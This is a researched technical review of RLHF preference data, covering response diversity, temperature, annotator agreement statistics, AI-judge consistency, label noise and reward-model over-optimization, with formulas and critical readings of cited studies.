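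They then tried to teach that value to two Llama models in four ways. Prompting gave the model ten chosen responses as examples. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the chosen responses. The other two methods trained the fine-tuned model further with either DPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. The table shows how often the judge preferred the resulting 8-billion-parameter model to the original, so 50% means no change.

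| Target value | Method | Ordinary samples, one model | Ordinary samples, 21 models | Varied responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompting | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Traditional | Fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Traditional | DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |
| Survival | Prompting | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Survival | Fine-tuning | 47% | 61% | 74% |
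| Survival | DPO | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Survival | GRPO | 49% | 65% | 80% |

Across both model sizes and all four values, the varied responses beat the 21 models in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompting the smaller model toward survival values. Ordinary sampling worked to some extent where the responses already varied. DPO on samples from one model raised the small model's win rate for self-expression to 68%, compared with 96% for DPO on varied responses.

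The comparison with 21 models is imperfect because PRISM's responses are older and much shorter. The first and last columns are easier to compare, since one model wrote both sets of responses and only the instruction changed. The same judge labeled the data and graded the results. That works for testing whether a model can learn the judge's preference at all, but it doesn't show that people would notice the same improvement.

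Zhang and colleagues then collected the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three varied responses and one ordinary one; in later turns, all four were varied. They acknowledge that their negative result is stronger than their positive one. The two dimensions are very broad, so a dataset that misses them has a serious gap, but a dataset that captures them may still miss narrower preferences.

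### What temperature changes

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses. Temperature changes the odds of individual tokens, and many different token sequences can express the same view.

Temperature has a more reliable effect on wording. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of English and Czech text, measured how varied the vocabulary was within stretches of 100 words and found at least as much variety at temperature 1 as at temperature 0 in every case except one model writing in Czech. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025), vocabulary at temperature 1 was almost as varied as in human writing, but the text turned nonsensical between 1.1 and 1.3.

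Temperature has less effect on ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 990 generated ideas into categories. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23, and at 2.0 the output was often too garbled to sort. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) tested the same 199 situations at temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 and found no detectable change in a combined measure of empathy and hedging. That test compares averages, so individual samples could still have varied more at higher temperatures.

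*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that higher temperatures did make outputs more diverse. Having the model reason in a mixture of languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at 2.0.

Models also differ widely in how much their responses vary. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict the survey answers of 340 people, ten times per person. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 23% to 40% of the variance in GPT-5.4-mini's answers, depending on the question, but only 2% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

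### Whether more models add variety

Another option is to sample from several models, but this helps only if they answer differently. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that they often don't. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of 25 models, at temperature 1, to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and calculated the similarity of every pair. The maximum score is 1, and responses to unrelated prompts score between 0.1 and 0.2.

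For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8. With a sampling method designed to increase variety, at temperature 2, 61% of response pairs from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

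These scores exaggerate the repetition. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Using responses from the original study, they found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Those percentages are well below 61%, so some of the repetition is real. They also measured an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across 15 newer models, which suggests that later models had not become more varied.

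Labeling the ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Among responses that offered only one metaphor, the share was 85%, so two of these drawn at random, usually from different models, would both use the river about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect a common human habit.

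### How well reward models and AI judges rate similar responses

When responses are close in quality, the scorer has to detect small differences. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four AI judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the responses. All three sets of scores correlated significantly less strongly with human ratings on responses of similar quality than on the full set.

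Part of that drop would occur with any scorer, because when the true differences are small, random error makes up more of the remaining variation and lowers the correlation with human judgments. Whatever the cause, a reward model may give clearly different scores to two responses that people like equally, and training then favors one of them for no good reason.

### Correctness can vary much more

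A model's responses can vary little in values and still vary in correctness. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) ran recent models three times on 25 hard engineering problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol solved 16 every time, eight only some of the time, and one never. Two of its runs picked at random would have different outcomes on about 21% of the problems, compared with the ceiling of about 8% for traditional values. The stronger GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run, which leaves no pairs with one right and one wrong answer.

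*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A small reasoning model, R1-1.5B, solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. If it had an 8% chance on every problem, it would solve about 93% within 32 attempts, so nearly all the variation in its correctness looks like sampling noise. Preference labels that favor the right answers would still be correct, even though the same model produced both the right and wrong answers.

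On most problems, a model's results vary less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems at temperature 0.3. On average, 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, though a higher temperature would probably have produced more mixed results. On very hard problems, a model may never produce a correct answer to compare. Epoch AI reports in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that the older GPT-5 failed ten research-level mathematics problems in every earlier run, then failed each of them 100 more times.

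## Do annotators agree less when the responses are alike?

Two careful people comparing the same pair of responses will sometimes choose differently. This should happen often when the responses are close in quality, as two samples from one model often are. Agreement rates are an imperfect test of this idea, because a low rate can also mean that people want different things or have no settled view.

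### What an agreement rate measures

Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B. Two annotators who choose independently, each with the same p, agree if both pick A or both pick B:

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)²

The table also gives the difference in scores that would produce each p under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Difference in scores | p | Two annotators agree |
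|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 62.5% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 90.5% |

Agreement rises slowly at first as p moves away from one half, because it depends on the square of that distance. At p = 0.75, three people in four prefer A, but two annotators disagree 37.5% of the time.

A dataset's agreement rate is the average of this quantity over all its pairs, and very different datasets can have the same average. Suppose p is 0.84 for every pair in one dataset. In another, half the pairs are clear, with p = 0.98, and the other half are exact ties. Both datasets have an agreement rate of 73%. Collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority would help in the uniform dataset, where the share of labels that match the more popular choice would rise from 84% to 93%. It would help little in the mixed dataset, because the clear pairs hardly need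 more labels and the majority label on a tie is as random as a single label.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimated p for the pairs in four preference datasets. Most pairs in PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback had no clear favorite, while most pairs in Skywork did. The UltraFeedback result shows that pairing responses from different models doesn't guarantee a clear favorite. But these estimates come largely from calibrated preference models rather than from many people labeling each pair.

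Liu and colleagues also allow for annotators who sometimes guess. If one of the two annotators judges carefully on a share η of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, the formula becomes

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)²

With η = 0.8, agreement on a clear pair (p = 0.95) falls from 90.5% to 82.4%. On a near-tie (p = 0.6) it falls only from 52% to 51.6%, so near-ties make careless annotators hard to detect. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on the three datasets without clear favorites, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to detect carelessness reliably, even under generous assumptions.

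Many studies report kappa or alpha instead of a percentage. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance gives 50%, an agreement rate of 73% is a kappa of 0.46.

### Agreement rates in the well-known datasets

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier work on summaries of Reddit posts, found 72% agreement among labelers.

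Anthropic's figure is lower, at about 63%, but *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, not among the crowdworkers themselves. Anthropic hadn't selected the workers for agreement, so the gap between 63% and 73% may reflect differences in the annotators as much as in the responses.

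Agreement rates also depend on the task. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, collected four human judgments per pair of responses. Agreement averaged 67.0% but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

How ties are handled can matter even more. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had graduate students relabel 720 of Anthropic's pairs, two students to a pair, with "no preference" as an option. The two students gave the same answer 59% of the time. Counting "no preference" as compatible with either choice raises the figure to 81%. When OpenAI's summarization team measured how often labelers and researchers agreed, it dropped every comparison on which either was indifferent, which probably removed many near-ties.

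### Stronger preferences are more stable

*Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more on pairs with distinct responses than on pairs with similar ones. Its reward models also matched annotators' choices more often when the responses were distinct. On Meta's helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model picked the annotator's choice for 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". A reward model may be bad at detecting small differences, so low accuracy on close pairs doesn't prove that people would disagree about them.

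Asking the same person twice is more direct. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
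| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people were judging answers to their own questions, yet almost a third of their preferences changed within three days. More surprisingly, so did a quarter of the "much better" choices. Part of the instability comes from the five-point scale, on which a switch to "about the same" counts as a change. Participants chose that option in 18% of judgments in the main dataset. Someone who chose it equally often but otherwise answered at random would match an earlier preference only about 41% of the time, so even the "slightly better" choices carried some information.

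The sample is small enough that a gap of 15 points or more between the two groups would turn up by chance about one time in six, even if strength of preference made no difference. The judgments also aren't independent, because they come from only ten people. The result is consistent with close pairs being less stable, but it doesn't establish that they are.

In each pair, one model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers, but it received notes about the user's life for only one of them. A language model then picked the 15 pairs with the most substantial differences from 100 candidates per person. Two samples from one model given the same input would usually be more alike, and choices between them might be even less stable.

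In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue that agreement depends largely on the gap in quality between the two responses. They illustrate this with two pairs of summaries from OpenAI's summarization data, each judged by 22 people. In the first pair, both summaries ask whether a road trip across the US should revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, and the vote was 11 to 11. In the second, the writer is dating a married man, and all 22 people chose the same summary. It explains that he is separated but still lives with his wife and that the writer's friends disapprove, while the rejected summary garbles the part about the friends.

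The examples are persuasive, but Gooding and Mansoor sorted their data by agreement and had no separate measure of quality. An even split could also come from two groups of similar size with opposite tastes. Even with 22 votes, an 11–11 result is compatible with any p from about 0.28 to 0.72.

### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

Comparing a person's repeated choices with the choices of other people helps to separate the causes. Let each annotator i have their own probability p_i of preferring A, and let p̄ be the average over annotators. Then

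P(two different people agree) = 1/2 + 2(p̄ − 1/2)²

P(one person agrees with their earlier choice) = 1/2 + 2(p̄ − 1/2)² + 2Var(p_i)

The extra term is twice the variance of p_i across people, so it is zero if everyone has the same preference. Suppose half of all annotators choose the shorter answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. Two people picked at random agree 50% of the time, as they would on a tie, but a person asked twice makes the same choice 82% of the time.

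| Cause of disagreement | Two people agree | One person repeats their choice |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are about equally good | Near 50% | Near 50% |
| People want different things | Can be near 50% | Well above 50% |
| Annotators have no stable view | Near 50% | Near 50% |

This assumes that people don't remember their earlier answers, since remembering would make them look more consistent than they are. It also can't distinguish people who find the two responses close from people who have no stable view about the quality in question. To tell them apart, a researcher could make one response plainly worse on that quality. People who had only found the responses close should then choose consistently, while people with no view about that quality would still choose at random.

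### When people want different things

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, unless everyone reported only ties or slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

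The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. For a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Annotators also disagreed over format, literary taste and technical level, and over prompts with more than one reasonable reading. For example, one response to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" gave a self-description, while the other gave a working command prompt. Errors in a response contributed to only 14% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.

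Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than noise. The categories can't prove that, because the researchers, not the annotators, supplied the reasons, and nobody judged the pairs a second time. Two people who can't decide between a long answer and a short one, and pick at random, could produce the same record as two people with firm and opposite tastes. Noise could also produce a figure close to 39% without any lasting difference in taste. If four annotators each independently preferred A with probability 0.88 on every pair, at least one would dissent on 40% of pairs.

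Their better evidence is that on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found A significantly better and at least one found B significantly better. The closeness of the responses does not explain this well on its own, although strong preferences also changed in the three-day retest.

The question annotators are asked can also create disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The responses came from the same collection, so the increase probably has little to do with how alike the responses were. Annotators can agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer but still disagree about how much each quality should count.

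### When annotators have no stable view

Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take this idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, and such answers became known as non-attitudes. Later work described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate instead of its 10% mortality rate, for instance, changes what people choose.

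Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, an existing dataset. They found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical prompt and response more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave no plausible basis for a strong view, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, a person scored a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The answer could be read as balanced or evasive. The classification is the researchers' own judgment and covers only cases selected for inconsistency, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are.

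In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 prompts are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random groups of prompts the same person had rated. They then split the annotators at the median on this measure, repeatedly drew five from each half and from the whole group, and compared the majority verdicts.

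The published figure of 18.6% doesn't match the counts in the paper's appendix. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure looks like the two counts added together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but only the 17 changes come from removing inconsistent annotators.

The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. PluriHarms deliberately includes milder and more severe versions of similar requests, and its prompts run from benign to harmful, as *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) describes. If an annotator carefully rates the mild version 20 and the severe one 90, their ratings will vary a lot within a theme. The less consistent half rated prompts about 13 points less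 harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias toward permissiveness, but some of those annotators may have been drawing finer distinctions.

Their evidence also comes from ratings of single items, not from choices between two responses. They concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. Their warning applies most to judgments about values, such as political neutrality or emotional support. Even there, an unstable label doesn't imply that the two responses are close.

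Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that people were inconsistent with themselves. Each student rated the responses one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between them in pairs. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their direct choice 60% of the time. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not in the other, and the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair.

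Two labels per pair are too few to support that conclusion, because whether two people disagree is partly luck. If two annotators labeled the earlier mixed dataset (half clear pairs, half exact ties) twice, disagreement in one round would have a correlation of only about 0.27 with disagreement in the other, even if the pairs stayed the same.

### AI judges that contradict themselves

Language models now supply many preference labels, and their judgments are easy to repeat. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each, with the same prompt and settings, on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test built from two-turn conversations. For each comparison, the model could pick either conversation or declare a tie. Agreement across a model's three runs, measured by alpha, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563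 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons, which means that two of its runs agreed, on average, on at most about 74% of comparisons.

Agreement between different people on the same test had an alpha of 0.478, which was higher than the agreement among Llama 3.1's own repeated judgments. The people did not judge the same conversations twice, so the study can't show whether they are more consistent than the model judges.

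Lower temperatures make judges more repeatable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), repeated runs at temperature 0.7 had a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.89 at another setting. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) had a Gemini model score how similarly two AI agents behaved. At temperature 0.7, a second run gave the same score 53.8% of the time and a score within one point 93.5% of the time. Shifts this small have little effect on an average score, but they can easily reverse a preference between two responses of nearly equal quality.

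As with the models Wang tested, more consistent answers aren't necessarily more reliable, because with sampling turned off, a judge that favors A over B by 52 to 48 would choose A almost every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that turning off sampling also lowered accuracy slightly on a test of whether summaries matched their sources, from 79.4% to 79.2% for Qwen 3 and by less than a point for the others. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

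They didn't check whether the contradictions fell mainly on close pairs. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. When AI judges scored individual outputs, their scores correlated at about 0.88 for some of the weakest models tested and at only 0.55 to 0.65 for the two strongest reasoning models. The paper's explanation is that strong outputs lack the obvious flaws of weak ones. Some of the drop may come only from a narrower spread in quality, as with the ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected.

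### Same-model and cross-model pairs

No published study appears to have measured agreement on same-model and cross-model pairs while keeping the prompts and annotators the same. The belief that annotators agree less on same-model pairs is an inference. Samples from one model tend to be alike, and annotators seem to agree less when responses are alike.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* comes closest to a direct comparison. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two high-temperature samples from one policy trained with reinforcement learning, and about 80% of the time when comparing a sample from a model trained only on examples with a human-written summary. If p were the same for every pair of a given kind, it would be 0.77 for the first kind and 0.89 for the second. But the gap may not be due to similarity alone, because only the second comparison included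 human writing, and the posts being summarized may also have differed.

In the same project, on pairs in which one supervised model wrote both summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Over the whole training set, which mixed many sources, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, so sharing a source model did not by itself bring agreement below the average. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their disagreements may therefore have come from details that one of them had missed, though people may also give way to each other in discussion.

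Differences in taste could even lower agreement when the responses are less alike. Two models with different habits will often produce answers that differ in length or in formatting, such as the use of headings, and these differences split annotators in *Diverging Preferences*. Two samples from one model are more likely to have a similar length and format. Annotators can therefore find a cross-model pair easy to tell apart and still split evenly over which response is better.

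A proper test would have the same people judge same-model and cross-model pairs on the same prompts, then judge them again some days later. Without the second round, a cross-model pair that people disagree on because their tastes differ would look just like a same-model near-tie.

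## What does a reward model learn from small or accidental differences?

When two responses are nearly tied and the pair has only one label, which response the reward model learns to favor depends partly on luck. The harm depends mainly on whether the labeling errors follow a pattern.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and each label then flips with probability e, whatever the responses contain. An annotator might click the wrong button, for instance. A label in favor of A can arise in two ways: the annotator prefers A and the label survives, or the annotator prefers B and the label flips. The dataset therefore records A as the chosen response with probability

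q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.7 and e = 0.2, q is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.62. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the better response still wins more often than it loses, and the more one-sided of two pairs stays more one-sided. The flips only shrink the distance between the better response's win rate and one half, in this case to 60% of what it was. The table shows the effect on three pairs. Its last two columns give the approximate number of labels a single pair would need for the majority to favor the better response 95% of the time.

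| True p | p after 20% flips | True score gap | Gap after flips | Labels needed, no flips | Labels needed, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1,080 | 3,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 1 | 9 |

For close pairs, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%.

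The last row also shows that large gaps shrink more than small ones. With 20% flips, no response can win more than 80% of the time, so no gap can look larger than 1.39. This creates a small problem for the Bradley-Terry model, in which gaps add up. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, flips make each of those gaps look like 0.57. The gap between A and C should then look like 1.14, but it looks like 0.99. No set of scores fits all three gaps, so the reward model can only approximate them.

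A reward model is usually trained on only one label per pair, but it can learn patterns that hold across pairs, for example that responses with arithmetic mistakes tend to lose. Random label flips cancel out across thousands of such pairs, as they would across repeated labels on one pair, but only if the flipped pairs don't share a pattern of their own.

### How much a near-tie can teach

Near-ties are the best pairs to label for estimating the size of a score gap, even though they look useless in that table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information one label provides about the gap is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 for an exact tie and falls to 0.0475 at p = 0.95. With 100 labels on a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2 for a tie and 0.46 for a clear pair with p = 0.95. Nearly all the labels on a clear pair agree, so it is hard to tell a gap of 3 from a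 gap of 4.

The same 100 labels would not settle which of two nearly equal responses is better. If the true gap is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.2, the estimate could easily favor the worse response. The clear pair's gap of 2.94 is more than six times its standard error of 0.46, so the better response is clear.

Random flips also destroy a larger share of the information in clear pairs than in close ones. Even if the flip rate is known to be 20%, a label on an exact tie keeps 36% of its information about the gap, while a label on the p = 0.95 pair keeps less than 10%. Out of 100 labels on the clear pair, about 23 now favor the worse response, and 19 of those are errors. The other 4 reflect real preferences for the worse response, but they can't be distinguished from the errors.

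All this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels and that the score measures quality. If annotators settle near-ties by picking the longer response, their labels on those pairs measure their preference for length rather than the quality of the responses.

### Experiments with flipped labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the data. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. Their predicted probabilities moved toward one half, as the formula implies. At that flip rate, a true preference of 0.9 appears in the data as 0.66. Accuracy doesn't measure this shift, because it depends only on which response gets the higher score.

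Shen and colleagues are too generous in describing performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. They report results as a percentage of the best accuracy, which makes losses look small because random guessing gets 50% accuracy. In the worst result, Llama 2 7B kept 78.9% of its best accuracy on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. If its best accuracy had been 70%, it would have fallen to 55%, losing three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of the other results were above 90%, a much smaller loss.

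The flips also made the predicted probabilities more realistic. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, called calibration error, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. That suggests the original model was overconfident, but it doesn't make the noisy model better, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts 50% would have no calibration error.

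They separately tested how the similarity of the two responses in a pair affects training. Anthropic's pairs, which come from models of one family, contain far more similar responses than UltraFeedback's. When trained only on pairs whose responses had an embedding similarity below 0.8, the smallest reward model often did better than it did with a random sample of the same number of pairs, but models with a billion parameters or more performed about the same. Including some similar pairs therefore did little harm to the larger models. The random sample also contained dissimilar pairs, so the test can't show whether similar pairs alone would train a model as well.

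A more recent study measures the cost in decisions instead of accuracy. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, the quality lost by taking the response that the learned reward ranks first when another is better. They prove that

regret ≤ c × (squared error of the learned reward)^(1/(3 − 2α))

where c is a constant and α runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that the best response is more often a clear winner. Leaving the constant aside, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 at α = 0 and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. Clear preferences help because a small error in the scores seldom changes which response comes first.

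In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, a small network learned a known reward from 16,384 comparisons. They replaced the true preference probability with a random value from 0.4 to 0.6 in between 10% and 80% of the comparisons. Regret rose with the share of altered comparisons and varied more between runs. They interpret this as the harm done by ambiguous pairs, but the responses in the altered pairs were no closer in quality than before. Since the random values average one half, altering 40% of the comparisons has the same effect as flipping 20% of all labels. The simulation therefore shows how much harm random errors do when the amount of data is fixed. Real near-ties should do less harm, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses reduces the reward only slightly.

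### Pairs that reward models disagree with

Errors in real labels may differ from the random flips that experimenters introduce. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for such errors in Anthropic's data. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the ten reward margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average gave the rejected response a higher reward even though they had been trained on the label.

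They then sorted the pairs by average margin, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone.

| Pairs, from lowest margin to highest | Typical margin | Accuracy of a model trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Negative | Below chance |
| Next 20% | Near zero | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Positive | Well above chance |

The near-ties are in the second-lowest 20% of pairs by margin, not the lowest 20%, which is easy to miss because Wang and colleagues call the margin "preference strength". In one near-tie, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask what kind of running or program the user wants. The average margin for that pair is 0.0027. In a pair from the lowest 20%, a user asks how to study for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one.", the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the margin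 is −5.86.

Flipping the labels in the lowest group turned it into useful training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 also disagreed with most of those labels, matching the original on only 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero and 95.6% of pairs with the highest margins. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in OpenAI's summarization data.

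The result for near-ties is roughly what the arithmetic predicts, because a model can't learn which response is better from labels that are close to coin tosses. Near-ties can still be useful in a full dataset because they show that the gap between two responses is small. That information matters only alongside pairs with larger gaps, and accuracy doesn't measure it.

It is less certain that the lowest group is mislabeled. The reward models learned the majority pattern in the labels and were then used to pick out the pairs that contradict it. A model trained only on those exceptions would do worse than chance on ordinary pairs whether the exceptions were mistakes or the sincere choices of people with less common tastes. GPT-4's verdicts are separate evidence, but they may follow some of the same patterns as the majority's labels.

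### Why accuracy can hold up while optimization fails

A reward model's accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs. But training a policy against the model, or generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, favors responses that the model overrates.

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. If someone generates 16 responses and keeps the top scorer, its quality will average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and error will add another 1.25 to its score. With 1,024 responses, both figures rise to 2.3. Half of the gain in score comes from error, but the responses still get better. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors are largest among the highest-scoring responses.

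Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found such a decline with pairs of responses from the same model. They sampled two responses to each of 10,000 instructions from one fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA 7B, and had people or simulated annotators (13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts) label them. With human labels, pushing the reward model's score higher improved the responses up to a point and then made them worse, which researchers call over-optimization. Labels from a single consistent GPT-4 prompt produced no such decline.

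To find out what causes over-optimization, Dubois and colleagues flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the simulated labels at random. They then picked the highest-scoring of n responses and had the simulated annotators judge it without added noise. Of the rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that caused over-optimization. Using 13 different simulated annotators without flips did not cause it, so random errors mattered more than stable differences between annotators.

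Those errors also seem to have made the trained policy worse. Human judges preferred the starting model to a fixed reference model 44% of the time, compared with 43% after reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels and 50% after training on the consistent GPT-4 labels. The two sets of labels also came from different annotators, so flipped labels may not explain the whole gap.

This is consistent with the formula, which describes the average over unlimited labels. Random flips preserve the order of the responses in that average, but in 10,000 pairs with one label each, they leave chance patterns that a reward model can learn. For example, it may overrate an unusual kind of response that happened to win a few times. If such responses are rare, the error barely affects accuracy, but a search through 1,024 candidates is likely to find one.

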